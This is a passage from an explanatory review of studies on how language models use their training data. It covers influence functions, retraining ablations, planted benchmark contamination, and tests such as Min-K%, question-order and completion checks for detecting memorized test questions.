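The type of memorization behind the errors changed with the problem. The earlier figure of 67%, the share of wrong tokens for which the local score was the highest, is for the usual GSM8K problems. That share would be 33% if all three sources were equally common. It fell to 47% with unusual numbers, but in counting it rose from 52% to 66%. Li and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mathematics problems make the model rely less on the preceding words and perhaps reason in a more structured way. However, the mid-range share rose from 13% to 30% at the same time, so some of the errors may have come from a different source of misleading associations.

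### Answer frequency and factual questions

For factual questions, researchers can use a more direct measure, the number of documents that answer the question. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, did this for nanochat, a family of small models pretrained entirely on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They searched a version with 97 million documents.

For each of about 14,000 questions from two benchmarks, Natural Questions and SQuAD, the researchers retrieved the 100 documents that best matched the question's keywords. They kept the documents that contained the correct answer as a string of text, then used a language model to check whether the passage around that string answered the question.

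This last step removes coincidental matches that a phrase count would include. One question asks whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about, and the benchmark's answer is Rihanna. The search found a page that mentions Rihanna, but only as someone who had worked with Icelandic musicians. For 73.9% of Natural Questions items, at least one retrieved document contained the answer string, but only 66.2% had a document that passed the final check. So about one in ten questions with a string match had only coincidental matches.

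Gu and colleagues sorted the questions by the number of documents that passed, from "rare" (1 to 5) to "high" (51 or more). Accuracy more than doubled from the rare group to the high group for the models with about 2 billion weights. The smallest models, with 561 million weights, showed no such increase, but they got only about 1% of the questions right. Because the search stopped at 100 documents, the high group could include answers that occur 60 times and answers that occur 60,000 times.

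The contrast was even greater between questions with and without a supporting document. The official 1.9-billion-parameter model gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the Natural Questions with support and 0.8% of those without. On SQuAD, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%.

Questions with more support may also be easier. When Gu and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer, it got 67.2% of the supported SQuAD questions right and 55.4% of the unsupported ones. They conclude that what a model learned in training complements what it reads in the prompt, but the difference could also come from difficulty. Even if all of it did, difficulty would account for a factor of only about 1.2. Without the passage, the model did more than seven times as well on the supported questions, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain that gap, although the two settings aren't perfectly comparable.

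The same kind of count would be much harder to interpret for the train problem, because a model can divide 120 km by 1.5 hours to get the speed even if no document gives the answer. When no document gives the first European country to abolish capital punishment, a model has little information to work from and will usually fail to name it.

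## Testing whether matched text causes the answer

To find out whether matches in the training data helped a model, researchers have to change the data or estimate the effect of changing it.

### Why a correlation can mislead

As with PIQA and with round numbers in arithmetic, questions with many matches may simply be easier. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and matches make no difference at all. With invented numbers, a researcher could see this:

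| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many matches | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| Few matches | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

The model scores 36 points higher on questions with many matches, although the matches had no effect on its answers. Difficulty is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the number of matches and the score. Comparing only questions of equal difficulty would remove the gap, but difficulty is hard to measure independently. People's ratings may not reflect how difficult the questions are for a language model. Another model's error rate isn't a much better measure, because that model probably trained on similar web pages, and the matches may have made the same questions easier for it too.

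Frequent terms also come with a lot of related text. A corpus that often mentions "km/h" will contain physics lessons, timetables and driving-test exercises, so a count of the phrase partly measures how much of this other text there is. If the model learned to divide from the lessons, the phrase count would still predict its success on the train problem.

If the matched text did help, the model may have recalled the answer from it or used it as practice for solving such questions. To tell which, an experiment must also test the model on questions whose answers it can't have memorized.

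### Retraining without the matched text

The most direct test is to train one model with the matched text and another without it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this for facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names appear together at least ten times in that text. The model got credit for a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings.

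For each fact the model had learned, they then removed every sentence that contained both names. If one of the names had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that contained that name without the other. They trained a second model on what was left.

The score fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% because new correct answers offset many of the losses. The first model got about 660 of the facts right, and the second model failed on 261 of those. But the second model also got about 160 facts right that the first had missed, partly because the removals had weakened the competing wrong answers. For example, with Warsaw largely gone from the data, Prague could outrank it as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

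So the model did not need the matched sentences for about 60% of the facts it had learned. The filter may have missed some of these sentences because they used unusual forms of a name, and some of the changes are probably random because each model was trained only once. Still, matched text should matter most for facts, and even for facts, the number of sentences linking two names seems to be partly a proxy for the amount of other text about them.

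Researchers often want to know what a single document contributed. The ideal test is again to remove it, retrain the model and compare, but testing each of five million documents this way means training the model five million times. The results could also be misleading. Training runs differ randomly, and this noise can hide the effect of one document. And if the corpus contains ten copies of the cyclist problem, removing any one of them may change nothing, even if the ten together taught the model how to solve it.

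### How influence estimates work

Influence functions are a way to estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining. They start from the model's loss on a text, which is higher the less probable the model finds that text. The calculation has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient q of the loss on the answer.
2. Calculate the gradient g of the loss on the training document in the same way.
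3. Estimate the curvature H (the Hessian), which describes how quickly the loss on the training data as a whole rises when the weights move away from their trained values.
4. Combine them:

influence ≈ qᵀ H⁻¹ g

A positive result means including the document should make the answer more probable. The curvature matters because the rest of the training data constrains some weights more than others, and a single document can't move the more constrained weights as far.

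In a model with only two weights, the answer might have the gradient (2, 1), document A (1, 4) and document B (2, 1). Multiplying the answer's gradient by each document's, weight by weight, and adding the products gives A a score of 2 + 4 = 6 and B a score of 4 + 1 = 5. If the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second, dividing each product by the curvature before adding gives A a score of 2 + 1 = 3 and B a score of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, so B ranks above A. Wang and colleagues' influence check used the version without curvature.

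For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common method, EK-FAC, treats the network's layers as independent. When Ruis and colleagues used it, they also left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

### Where the estimates are weak

The estimates can be very accurate for simple models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) found that they closely matched the changes from retraining a basic classifier of handwritten digits.

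Influence function estimates match the results of retraining much less well for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three causes. The formula describes small changes around the trained weights, but a model retrained from scratch may end up with very different weights. The calculation also includes a damping term that keeps the weights close to their trained values. Finally, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of the difference after retraining comes from the extra training.

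Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates are instead a good approximation of the effect of removing a document while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. For the train problem, an estimate therefore describes how the finished model would change if someone nudged it away from the cyclist text, but it doesn't reliably describe a model that never saw that text.

A further problem is that an example's influence fades as training continues, as Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) showed in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. Even so, they found that a few training steps on the influential examples could correct a model's mistakes.

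In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests on fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones and checked whether influence estimates traced a harmful answer to the harmful examples. On Llama 2, the three methods they tried picked a harmful example at most 7.3% of the time, while a simple comparison of the model's internal representations did so 97.7% of the time. The methods did better on arithmetic, where 94% to 99% of the top examples used the same type of calculation as the test problem. But the researchers assumed that similar examples were the true causes and didn't check this by removing them. They also didn't test EK-FAC.

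### Ruis and colleagues' study of reasoning

The main study to apply influence estimates to reasoning appeared in November 2024. Ruis and colleagues examined two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. The data is proprietary, but the researchers could use it because several of them, including Ruis during the project, worked at Cohere. They published the questions, the models' answers and some of the relevant documents, but outsiders can't repeat the search.

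Estimating the influence of every pretraining document on one answer takes about as much computing as pretraining. The researchers therefore sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens, taking six from every batch the models trained on.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematics was simple:

- two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model;
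- the slope of the line through two points, for both models;
- linear equations, for the larger model.

The researchers chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, and no answer was a fraction. They then ranked the 5 million passages by their influence on each complete answer, including the chain of thought.

#### Did the answers appear among the influential documents?

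For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential passages (the top 0.01%) for the answer. For arithmetic questions, they also counted the answer as found if the steps appeared in separate passages, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

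The 7.4% is slightly puzzling because they also describe it as two cases, which would be 5% of 40 questions. With either figure, the contrast with the factual questions is large.

The absence of mathematical answers from the top 500 passages would mean little if the sample didn't contain them. The researchers searched part of the sample and found at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in passages outside the top 500, and a full answer for one. They found only three steps for the slope and equation problems. So there is fairly good evidence that the models had the arithmetic answers available and didn't rely on them, but the evidence is thin for the other two tasks, which were the only ones the larger model was given.

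#### Documents that show the procedure

For the slope problems, one influential passage was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. Passages that showed the calculation appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Passages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, were about ten times as common near the top as in the sample overall. Code was also overrepresented among the passages that made the answers less likely.

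A passage that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others, which is the second piece of evidence for procedures. In a blog post about the study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues give the example of two slope problems that differed only in their numbers. Their influence scores across all 5 million passages had a correlation of 0.89. For factual questions, the average correlation was only 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. We would expect this if the model learned a method for slopes but had to learn each fact separately.

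Formatting explains part of this, however. The correlation fell to 0.55 for two problems that needed the same mathematics but had differently formatted answers. Two control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning had a correlation of 0.38. The average for linear equations was only 0.16, so the evidence for a shared procedure comes mostly from slopes and arithmetic.

Individual passages also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models draw on many documents for mathematics. But in the larger model, the top passages had a bigger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, which fits that interpretation less well. The bigger share may be noise, since the highest-ranked passage for one problem was unrelated to it.

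#### Two models, two rankings

The two models had 36 questions in common. For each one, the researchers compared how the same 5 million passages had influenced the smaller and the larger model. The average correlation was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered in identical words.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the larger model relied on very different data, but the scores may instead be mostly noise. The high correlations between slope problems don't rule this out, because those scores came from the same model, document gradients and curvature estimate, and would therefore share many of the same errors. However, passages about slopes ranked near the top in both models, which pure noise wouldn't produce. The general type of influential text therefore looks more reliable than the exact rank of any one document.

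#### What the sample could have missed

The sample was only a small part of the pretraining data, so if the models relied on rare pages with the exact answers, the study would have missed nearly all of them. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that such reliance would reverse their conclusion. They think it unlikely because the passages they found were clearly relevant, the scores correlated within each task, and many arithmetic steps were in the sample without being influential. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare pages for small subtractions and multiplications.

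They also left out the fine-tuning data, although the answers came from fine-tuned models. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning and found that difficult mathematics examples helped with code, while easy code examples helped with mathematics. This makes it more plausible that models learn something broader than individual answers, but the paper didn't test what Cohere's models learned from fine-tuning.

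To test whether their influence estimates reflected causal effects, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, some of which required arithmetic, then removed 2,000 of the questions and retrained. Accuracy was 57% after random removal, 38% after removing the examples EK-FAC ranked as most influential, and 43% after removing those ranked highest by simple gradient similarity, so EK-FAC's curvature correction added only a little. The results support the method for fine-tuning, but they didn't repeat the test for pretraining because of the cost.

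### What later tests found

Sindlinger and colleagues point out that Ruis and colleagues didn't isolate the property they cared about. A passage about slopes may score highly because it shows the procedure, or because it has the same layout, symbols or vocabulary as the model's answer.

They could check the influence estimates against their own experiments because they knew which sentences contained each fact and which facts the second model had failed to learn without those sentences. For the facts it failed to learn, they tested whether the estimates could find the relevant sentences. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned both names in the fact. Of the top results from one method, K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one.

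This weakens one of Ruis and colleagues' arguments. If the sentences that state a fact often rank low even when removing them makes the model fail, an answer's absence from the top of a ranking is not strong evidence that the model didn't learn from it. Their contrast between factual and mathematical questions is harder to dismiss, because they used the same procedure for both. But the estimates could be worse at identifying the text that influenced a long chain of thought than the text that influenced a short fact.

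In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide more encouraging evidence. They studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "themselves" and the noun it refers to, in models with 67 million weights. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then removed those 60,000 sentences and retrained from scratch.

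Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of 12 points more than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and it also fell more than after removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary. So influence estimates can identify text that matters in pretraining, even when that text doesn't look like the test question. Matching questions by shared words may therefore miss the most useful training text. But the models were small, and a result about grammar may not hold for mathematics.

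The evidence about individual documents is weaker in a study of arithmetic. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that blocks of worked examples appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of the training data, with an average effect near zero. Rankings of individual blocks didn't carry over from one training run to another. But the study does support the finding about code. After the same amount of arithmetic training, a model with 86 million weights that had first trained on code got 130 of 200 test problems right, while one that had first trained on web text got 26.

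### Planting test questions at known doses

Researchers can add matches to the pretraining data instead of looking for existing ones. In a controlled pretraining experiment, they train otherwise identical models on data with different numbers of copies of a test question. Because they choose the number, it can't depend on how easy or popular the question is.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with full solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on web text, using 20 training tokens per weight, and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set to the training data.

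Including up to 10 copies of the test set in the training text made almost no difference to the scores. At around 100 copies the scores rose sharply, and with the most copies the models reached the maximum score. These are large amounts, since one copy is about 1.4 million tokens and 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text.

The loss was much more sensitive. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that even one copy made the correct solutions more probable than any amount of ordinary training could. They extrapolated from a few small models to unlimited computing, so the exact comparison is unreliable. But the result still shows that token probabilities can reveal an effect of exposure long before the model gets more answers right.

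#### Recall without skill

Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems without changing the numbers and, in a separate version, changed the numbers but kept the wording. The largest model solved at most two of the 5,000 problems (0.04%) in either version, no matter how many copies of the originals it had been trained on. If the train problem had been among them, such a model would have answered 80 km/h to the original wording but failed when "covers" was changed to "travels".

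They conclude that the gains came almost entirely from verbatim memorization. That seems right for these models, but the models without any copies scored between 0% and 0.04%, so they had no skill in competition mathematics that the solutions could have improved. A more capable model might learn something general from the same text, as Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning on semantic duplicates suggests.

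Memorized solutions were also sensitive to the randomness with which language models usually choose each token. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies, but only by a factor of about 2 for models trained on 10 or fewer. The drop was largest for long solutions. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing each memorized token, it has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens in a row, but less than a 2% chance of reproducing 400.

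Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also changed the effect. It lowered the loss on the test set for models with fewer than 10 copies and raised it for models with more. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the heavily contaminated models forgot memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve problems.

#### Many experiments in one training run

Training a new model for every dose is expensive, so these experiments usually use small models. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the cost by running ten experiments at once, on subjects including contamination, privacy and fictional facts. They retrained an Olmo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, replacing 1.8% of the text with material for the experiments. They also trained versions with up to 2.7 billion weights.

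One experiment could affect another, for example if planted mathematics problems also improved scores on a contaminated benchmark. The researchers checked for this beforehand by training existing checkpoints further on the experimental data and measuring whether the experiments affected each other's results. The test detected known links between some benchmarks but found only negligible interactions among the ten experiments they chose. They also reproduced the findings of five earlier studies that had used separate training runs.

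The contamination experiment planted benchmark questions with the correct option in the training data. Four copies inflated the score by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies by 19 points, even though all the planted text made up only about 0.05% of the training data. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than a few others, while on MATH it has to write a whole solution and keep its steps consistent.

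In another experiment, researchers replaced 0.09% of the training text with computer-generated school mathematics problems rather than copies of the test. The model became significantly better at new problems of the same kind. It also solved some that needed more steps than any it had trained on, including one with 11 steps. The improvement on these longer problems was small, but it couldn't have come from memorized answers.

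Small models trained on the planted copies of MATH learned answers that they could use only in the original wording, while a larger model trained on the practice problems learned a method that it could extend a little. The type of text, its variety and the model's ability may each have contributed to this difference, and no single experiment here varied all three.

### Do results from small models carry over?

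In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether small and large models respond to training data in the same way. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten different datasets and measured their loss on six tests. In general, the datasets that gave small models lower loss also gave large models lower loss. This held for models with 57 million weights, which used 175 times less compute than the largest. On some tests, it held even when the small model's answers were no better than guesses. The relationship was weaker for the smallest models on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

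This need not contradict the near-zero correlation between Cohere's two models, because the studies compared different things. Khaddaj and colleagues changed the whole dataset and retrained models to measure the effect, while Ruis and colleagues estimated the effects of single passages. Researchers may well be able to use small models to learn which kind of data helps, but not which documents a larger model depends on.

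Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of planted copies, but also lost that advantage sooner when trained on additional fresh text. The extra training started to reduce the benefit at about 32 copies in a model with 34 million weights, and at a single copy in one with 93 million.

Developers now train models on far more than the 20 tokens per weight that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their main experiment. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on about 185 tokens per weight, assuming one pass through its pretraining corpus, and it has 93 times as many weights as their largest model. A researcher who finds three copies of a test question in Olmo 3's data therefore can't use the jump at 100 copies as a threshold for deciding whether those three affected the larger model's answer.

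## Indirect tests when the training data are withheld

When a developer withholds its training data, researchers can still look for traces of a benchmark question in the model's behaviour. For example, the model may assign unusually high probability to the question's wording, or it may complete the question when given only the first half. Researchers can also compare models without knowing what each one was trained on.

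| Test | Access it needs | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Probabilities of a chosen text | The model trained on this text or a close copy |
| Item order | Probabilities of a chosen text | The model trained on the benchmark file in its published order |
| Masked words | Text output | The model remembers the wording |
| Completion | Text output, preferably without chat formatting | The model remembers the wording |
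| Fresh or rewritten questions | Text output | The score depends partly on familiar questions |
| Equal practice | Weights that researchers can fine-tune | One model led because it had practised more |
| Free generation | A base model that can write without a prompt | The rough mix of text types in the corpus |

### Checking how predictable a text is

Training makes a model assign higher probabilities to the texts it trains on. Membership inference uses this to guess whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest score is the average log probability of the text's tokens, but plain sentences score highly whether or not the model has seen them. Min-K%, a method from 2023, therefore counts only the k% of tokens that the model considers least likely:

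score = average of log p(token | preceding text) over those tokens.

An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives low probability, and training on the text raises those probabilities. Suppose the two least likely tokens in the train problem are "covers" and "120", and one model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. Its score is (ln 0.02 + ln 0.01) / 2 ≈ −4.3. Another model gives them 0.2 and 0.5, for a score of about −1.2, so a researcher might conclude that the second model trained on the problem.

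Ravichander and colleagues tried Min-K% on the open-weight model Llama 2, using passages from books. With k set to 5, it flagged only 10% of the passages from books they had classed as training data, but 99.5% of the passages it flagged came from those books. However, those books were popular ones, while the comparison books were published in 2023, after the model's training data ended. People quote popular books on many websites, and new books contain new names and events. Either difference could make the popular books more predictable, even if the developer had never trained the model on the books themselves.

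Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also cite research in which membership inference did little better than chance on language models, partly because developers usually make only a few passes over an enormous corpus when training a model.

The same confound arises if a researcher compares benchmark questions from 2021 with questions from 2025. A fairer comparison would use questions of the same age and type that the developer happened to leave out, but outsiders don't know which ones they are. Researchers still use Min-K% as a supporting check. For example, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used it to help assess whether Olmo 3 had forgotten particular scientific claims.

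### Testing whether a model remembers the order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares a benchmark with shuffled versions of itself instead of comparing old texts with new ones.

Suppose a benchmark file lists the train problem just before a problem about apples. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to expect apples after trains. A model that trained on the file may have learned the sequence, and would then give the whole file a higher probability in its published order than in most other orders. With m random shuffles, the basic test calculates

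p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1).

A small p means that the model's preference for the published order is unlikely to be chance. But with 100 shuffles, p can't fall below about 0.01, and each extra shuffle means running the model on the whole file again. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into about 50 blocks and shuffle the questions within each one. For each block, they calculate

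s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders),

and then use a t-test to check whether the average s is above zero.

To find out how sensitive the test is, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text in which they had planted ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The test detected all seven sets planted at least ten times and none of the three planted once. In a further experiment, detection became fairly reliable at around four copies.

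They also tested several public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. On GSM8K, for instance, the p-values for Llama 2, Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which is only borderline evidence given that they ran about 30 tests.

Unlike Min-K%, the test has a known false positive rate, but only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. If a file groups similar questions together or numbers them, a model may assign the published order a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files had this problem. They excluded the files that the test flagged even for models that couldn't have trained on MMLU.

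A negative result on the question-order test doesn't rule out contamination. The developer may have shuffled the questions before training, or the corpus may have contained reworded versions, and in either case the model would not assign a higher probability to the published order. A positive result shows that the training data included the benchmark file, but not which answers the model recalls. A model could memorize that a question about apples follows one about trains and still calculate the train's speed by dividing 120 by 1.5.

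### Masking the surprising words

Most closed models don't provide the probabilities that these two tests require. In March 2025, Ravichander and colleagues introduced a test that needs only the model's text output. They use a small language model to find words in a passage that are hard to guess from context. They then mask these words one at a time and ask the larger model to fill each gap. In an optional step, they discard any word that a weaker chat model can also guess.

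They counted a fiction passage as memorized if GPT-4 restored at least two masked words. When they masked characters' names, 82% of the flagged passages came from the popular books, compared with 57% when they asked GPT-4 to continue each passage instead. Guessing would give about 50%. The masking test can also work when a model no longer repeats a text at length. One version flagged 14 of the 100 articles in the New York Times lawsuit and 6 of 100 CNN articles published after the model's training data ended. However, both tests again compare older texts with newer ones.

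For benchmarks, they ran a more controlled experiment on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions. GPT-3.5, whose training data ended before GPQA's release, restored 6.6% of the masked words. After they fine-tuned it on the questions, it restored 84.8%. The test can detect heavy exposure, but fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace than a few copies in a pretraining corpus.

On a real benchmark, ARC-Challenge, GPT-4 restored seven of 51 masked words (about 14%). One was "photosynthesis" in a question about what the process produces. A model that knows school science could guess this word without having seen the question. Numbers can be guessable too. If a researcher masks "120" in the train problem, a model may supply it because trains in textbook problems often travel 120 km. Restoring a less common number, such as 137, would be better evidence of memorization.

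A failure to restore the words, like a failed completion, doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data, particularly when the model is small. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 restored about seven times as many surprising words as the 7-billion version.

### Asking the model to finish the question

A completion test gives the model the beginning of a benchmark question and checks whether it produces the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Other researchers had already reported that these models improved at mathematics even when training rewarded their answers at random.

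Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of every question, had it always choose the most likely next token, and counted exact completions. Their main benchmark was MATH-500, which consists of 500 problems from the MATH test set. AMC, like AIME, is a school competition, and the version of LiveMathBench they used came out in May 2025, after Qwen2.5. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly:

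| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one example, a Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly continued with a question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then gave the right answer, 7. When given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%.

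A model can sometimes guess the end of a question it has never seen. If the train problem is cut at 60%, leaving "A train covers 120 km in 1.5", many models could add "hours; what is its speed?" When Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each MATH-500 question, even Llama completed 17.8% exactly. When they showed only 40%, which makes guessing much harder, Llama's rate fell to 0.6%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2%.

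This is strong evidence that the Qwen models were trained on many of these questions or close copies of them. The comparison with Llama shows that most MATH-500 questions aren't simply predictable, and the two AIME contests have the same format but are a year apart. Mathematical skill might explain a correct answer to a complete question, but not how a model could supply the missing numbers when given only half of one. The result doesn't show at which stage of training the questions appeared, or how often. Wu and colleagues suspect they came from web sources that included worked solutions, because Qwen's completions often came with coherent reasoning.

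In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with other models. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B but no sign of memorization in Llama 3.1 or Olmo 2.

### Did memory explain the gains from random rewards?

Wu and colleagues also argued that memorization explains why random rewards helped Qwen. If a coin toss decides the reward, or score, that an answer gets in reinforcement learning, the reward contains no information about which answers are right. Yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 and did little for Llama.

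They suggest that the cause is a rule that limits how far each update can move a token's probability, here to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already favours, including memorized answers.

To test this, they generated arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, which Qwen couldn't have seen before. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance on problems with five or ten steps. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

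But besides being new, these problems are bare calculations, often with long decimal answers, while MATH-500 contains word problems, algebra and geometry. Much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 may also have come from learning to use the chat format. The original model already scored much higher without that format, and training on random rewards largely brought its score with the format up to that level.

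Yan and colleagues found further signs of memorization. As they trained Qwen on incorrect rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, even though the text as a whole became less so. Neither Llama nor Olmo showed this pattern. However, when they studied the mechanism inside the network, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it right only after training, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

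In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* by Mao, Yu and colleagues challenged the idea that random rewards work only by helping models recall leaked answers. They trained two checkpoints of Olmo 2 on newly generated school mathematics problems, one from the end of pretraining and one that had also gone through 5 billion tokens of midtraining. In one experiment, both checkpoints learned from the same written answers and random rewards, so any difference had to come from the models themselves.

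When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points on average over 16 runs, compared with 2.9 for the earlier one. Results varied widely between runs. The best run, which used the earlier checkpoint's answers, raised the later checkpoint's score from 13.5% to 80%, although the average gain in that condition was only 4.5 points.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A later midtraining checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never got above 23% without it. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't use reliably.

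Olmo 2 can't have memorized problems that didn't exist when it was trained, so these gains don't require leaked test questions. It may still have trained on similar problems, since midtraining included material chosen for particular tasks. This doesn't contradict the completion test, because Qwen could have memorized much of MATH-500 and still improved partly for other reasons.

### Completing text that wasn't in the training data

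A completion doesn't prove that the exact text was in the training data either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed memorized text from the training data and retrained, and the retrained models still completed some of that text verbatim.

Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave each model the first 25 and checked whether it produced the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 152,000 of these sequences exactly. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of the completed sequences and trained new models from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

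The researchers checked a random sample of the remaining completions and found near-copies of all of them in the original corpus. The filter had missed these near-copies because of small differences, perhaps in punctuation or spacing. When the researchers instead deleted every passage that shared any run of five tokens with a memorized sequence, about 1% of the completions remained. These were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model creatively producing the missing text.

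They also showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, for example by replacing half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could reproduce one of the original texts word for word. A dishonest developer could therefore train a model on a benchmark and still pass an n-gram check.

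Qwen's corpus may therefore have contained close copies of the MATH-500 questions instead of the exact wording. Close copies would also inflate the benchmark score, but a search for the exact wording might not find them.

### Using fresh or rewritten questions

Researchers can avoid having to determine whether a problem was in the training data by testing models on problems too new to have been included. If a model does much better on older problems than on equally difficult new ones, its score on the older ones probably overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar problems. This works with closed models, since it requires only their answers.

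Fresh questions are hard to make comparable to older ones. A new competition may be harder than last year's, and 30 AIME questions are too few to measure a small difference in scores. Researchers can generate as many arithmetic problems as they want, but these test a much narrower skill than a benchmark such as MATH. Once new questions are published, developers can also collect them to train the next model, so the questions stop being fresh.

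Rewriting existing questions, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with MATH, keeps more of each question constant. But changing 120 km to 137 km in the train problem also makes the division harder, so a lower score might reflect weak arithmetic rather than lost recall. The next section covers similar changes to logic puzzles.

Fresh questions also don't reveal practice on the same type of problem, which raised scores on unseen murder mysteries in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments.

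### Giving every model the same practice

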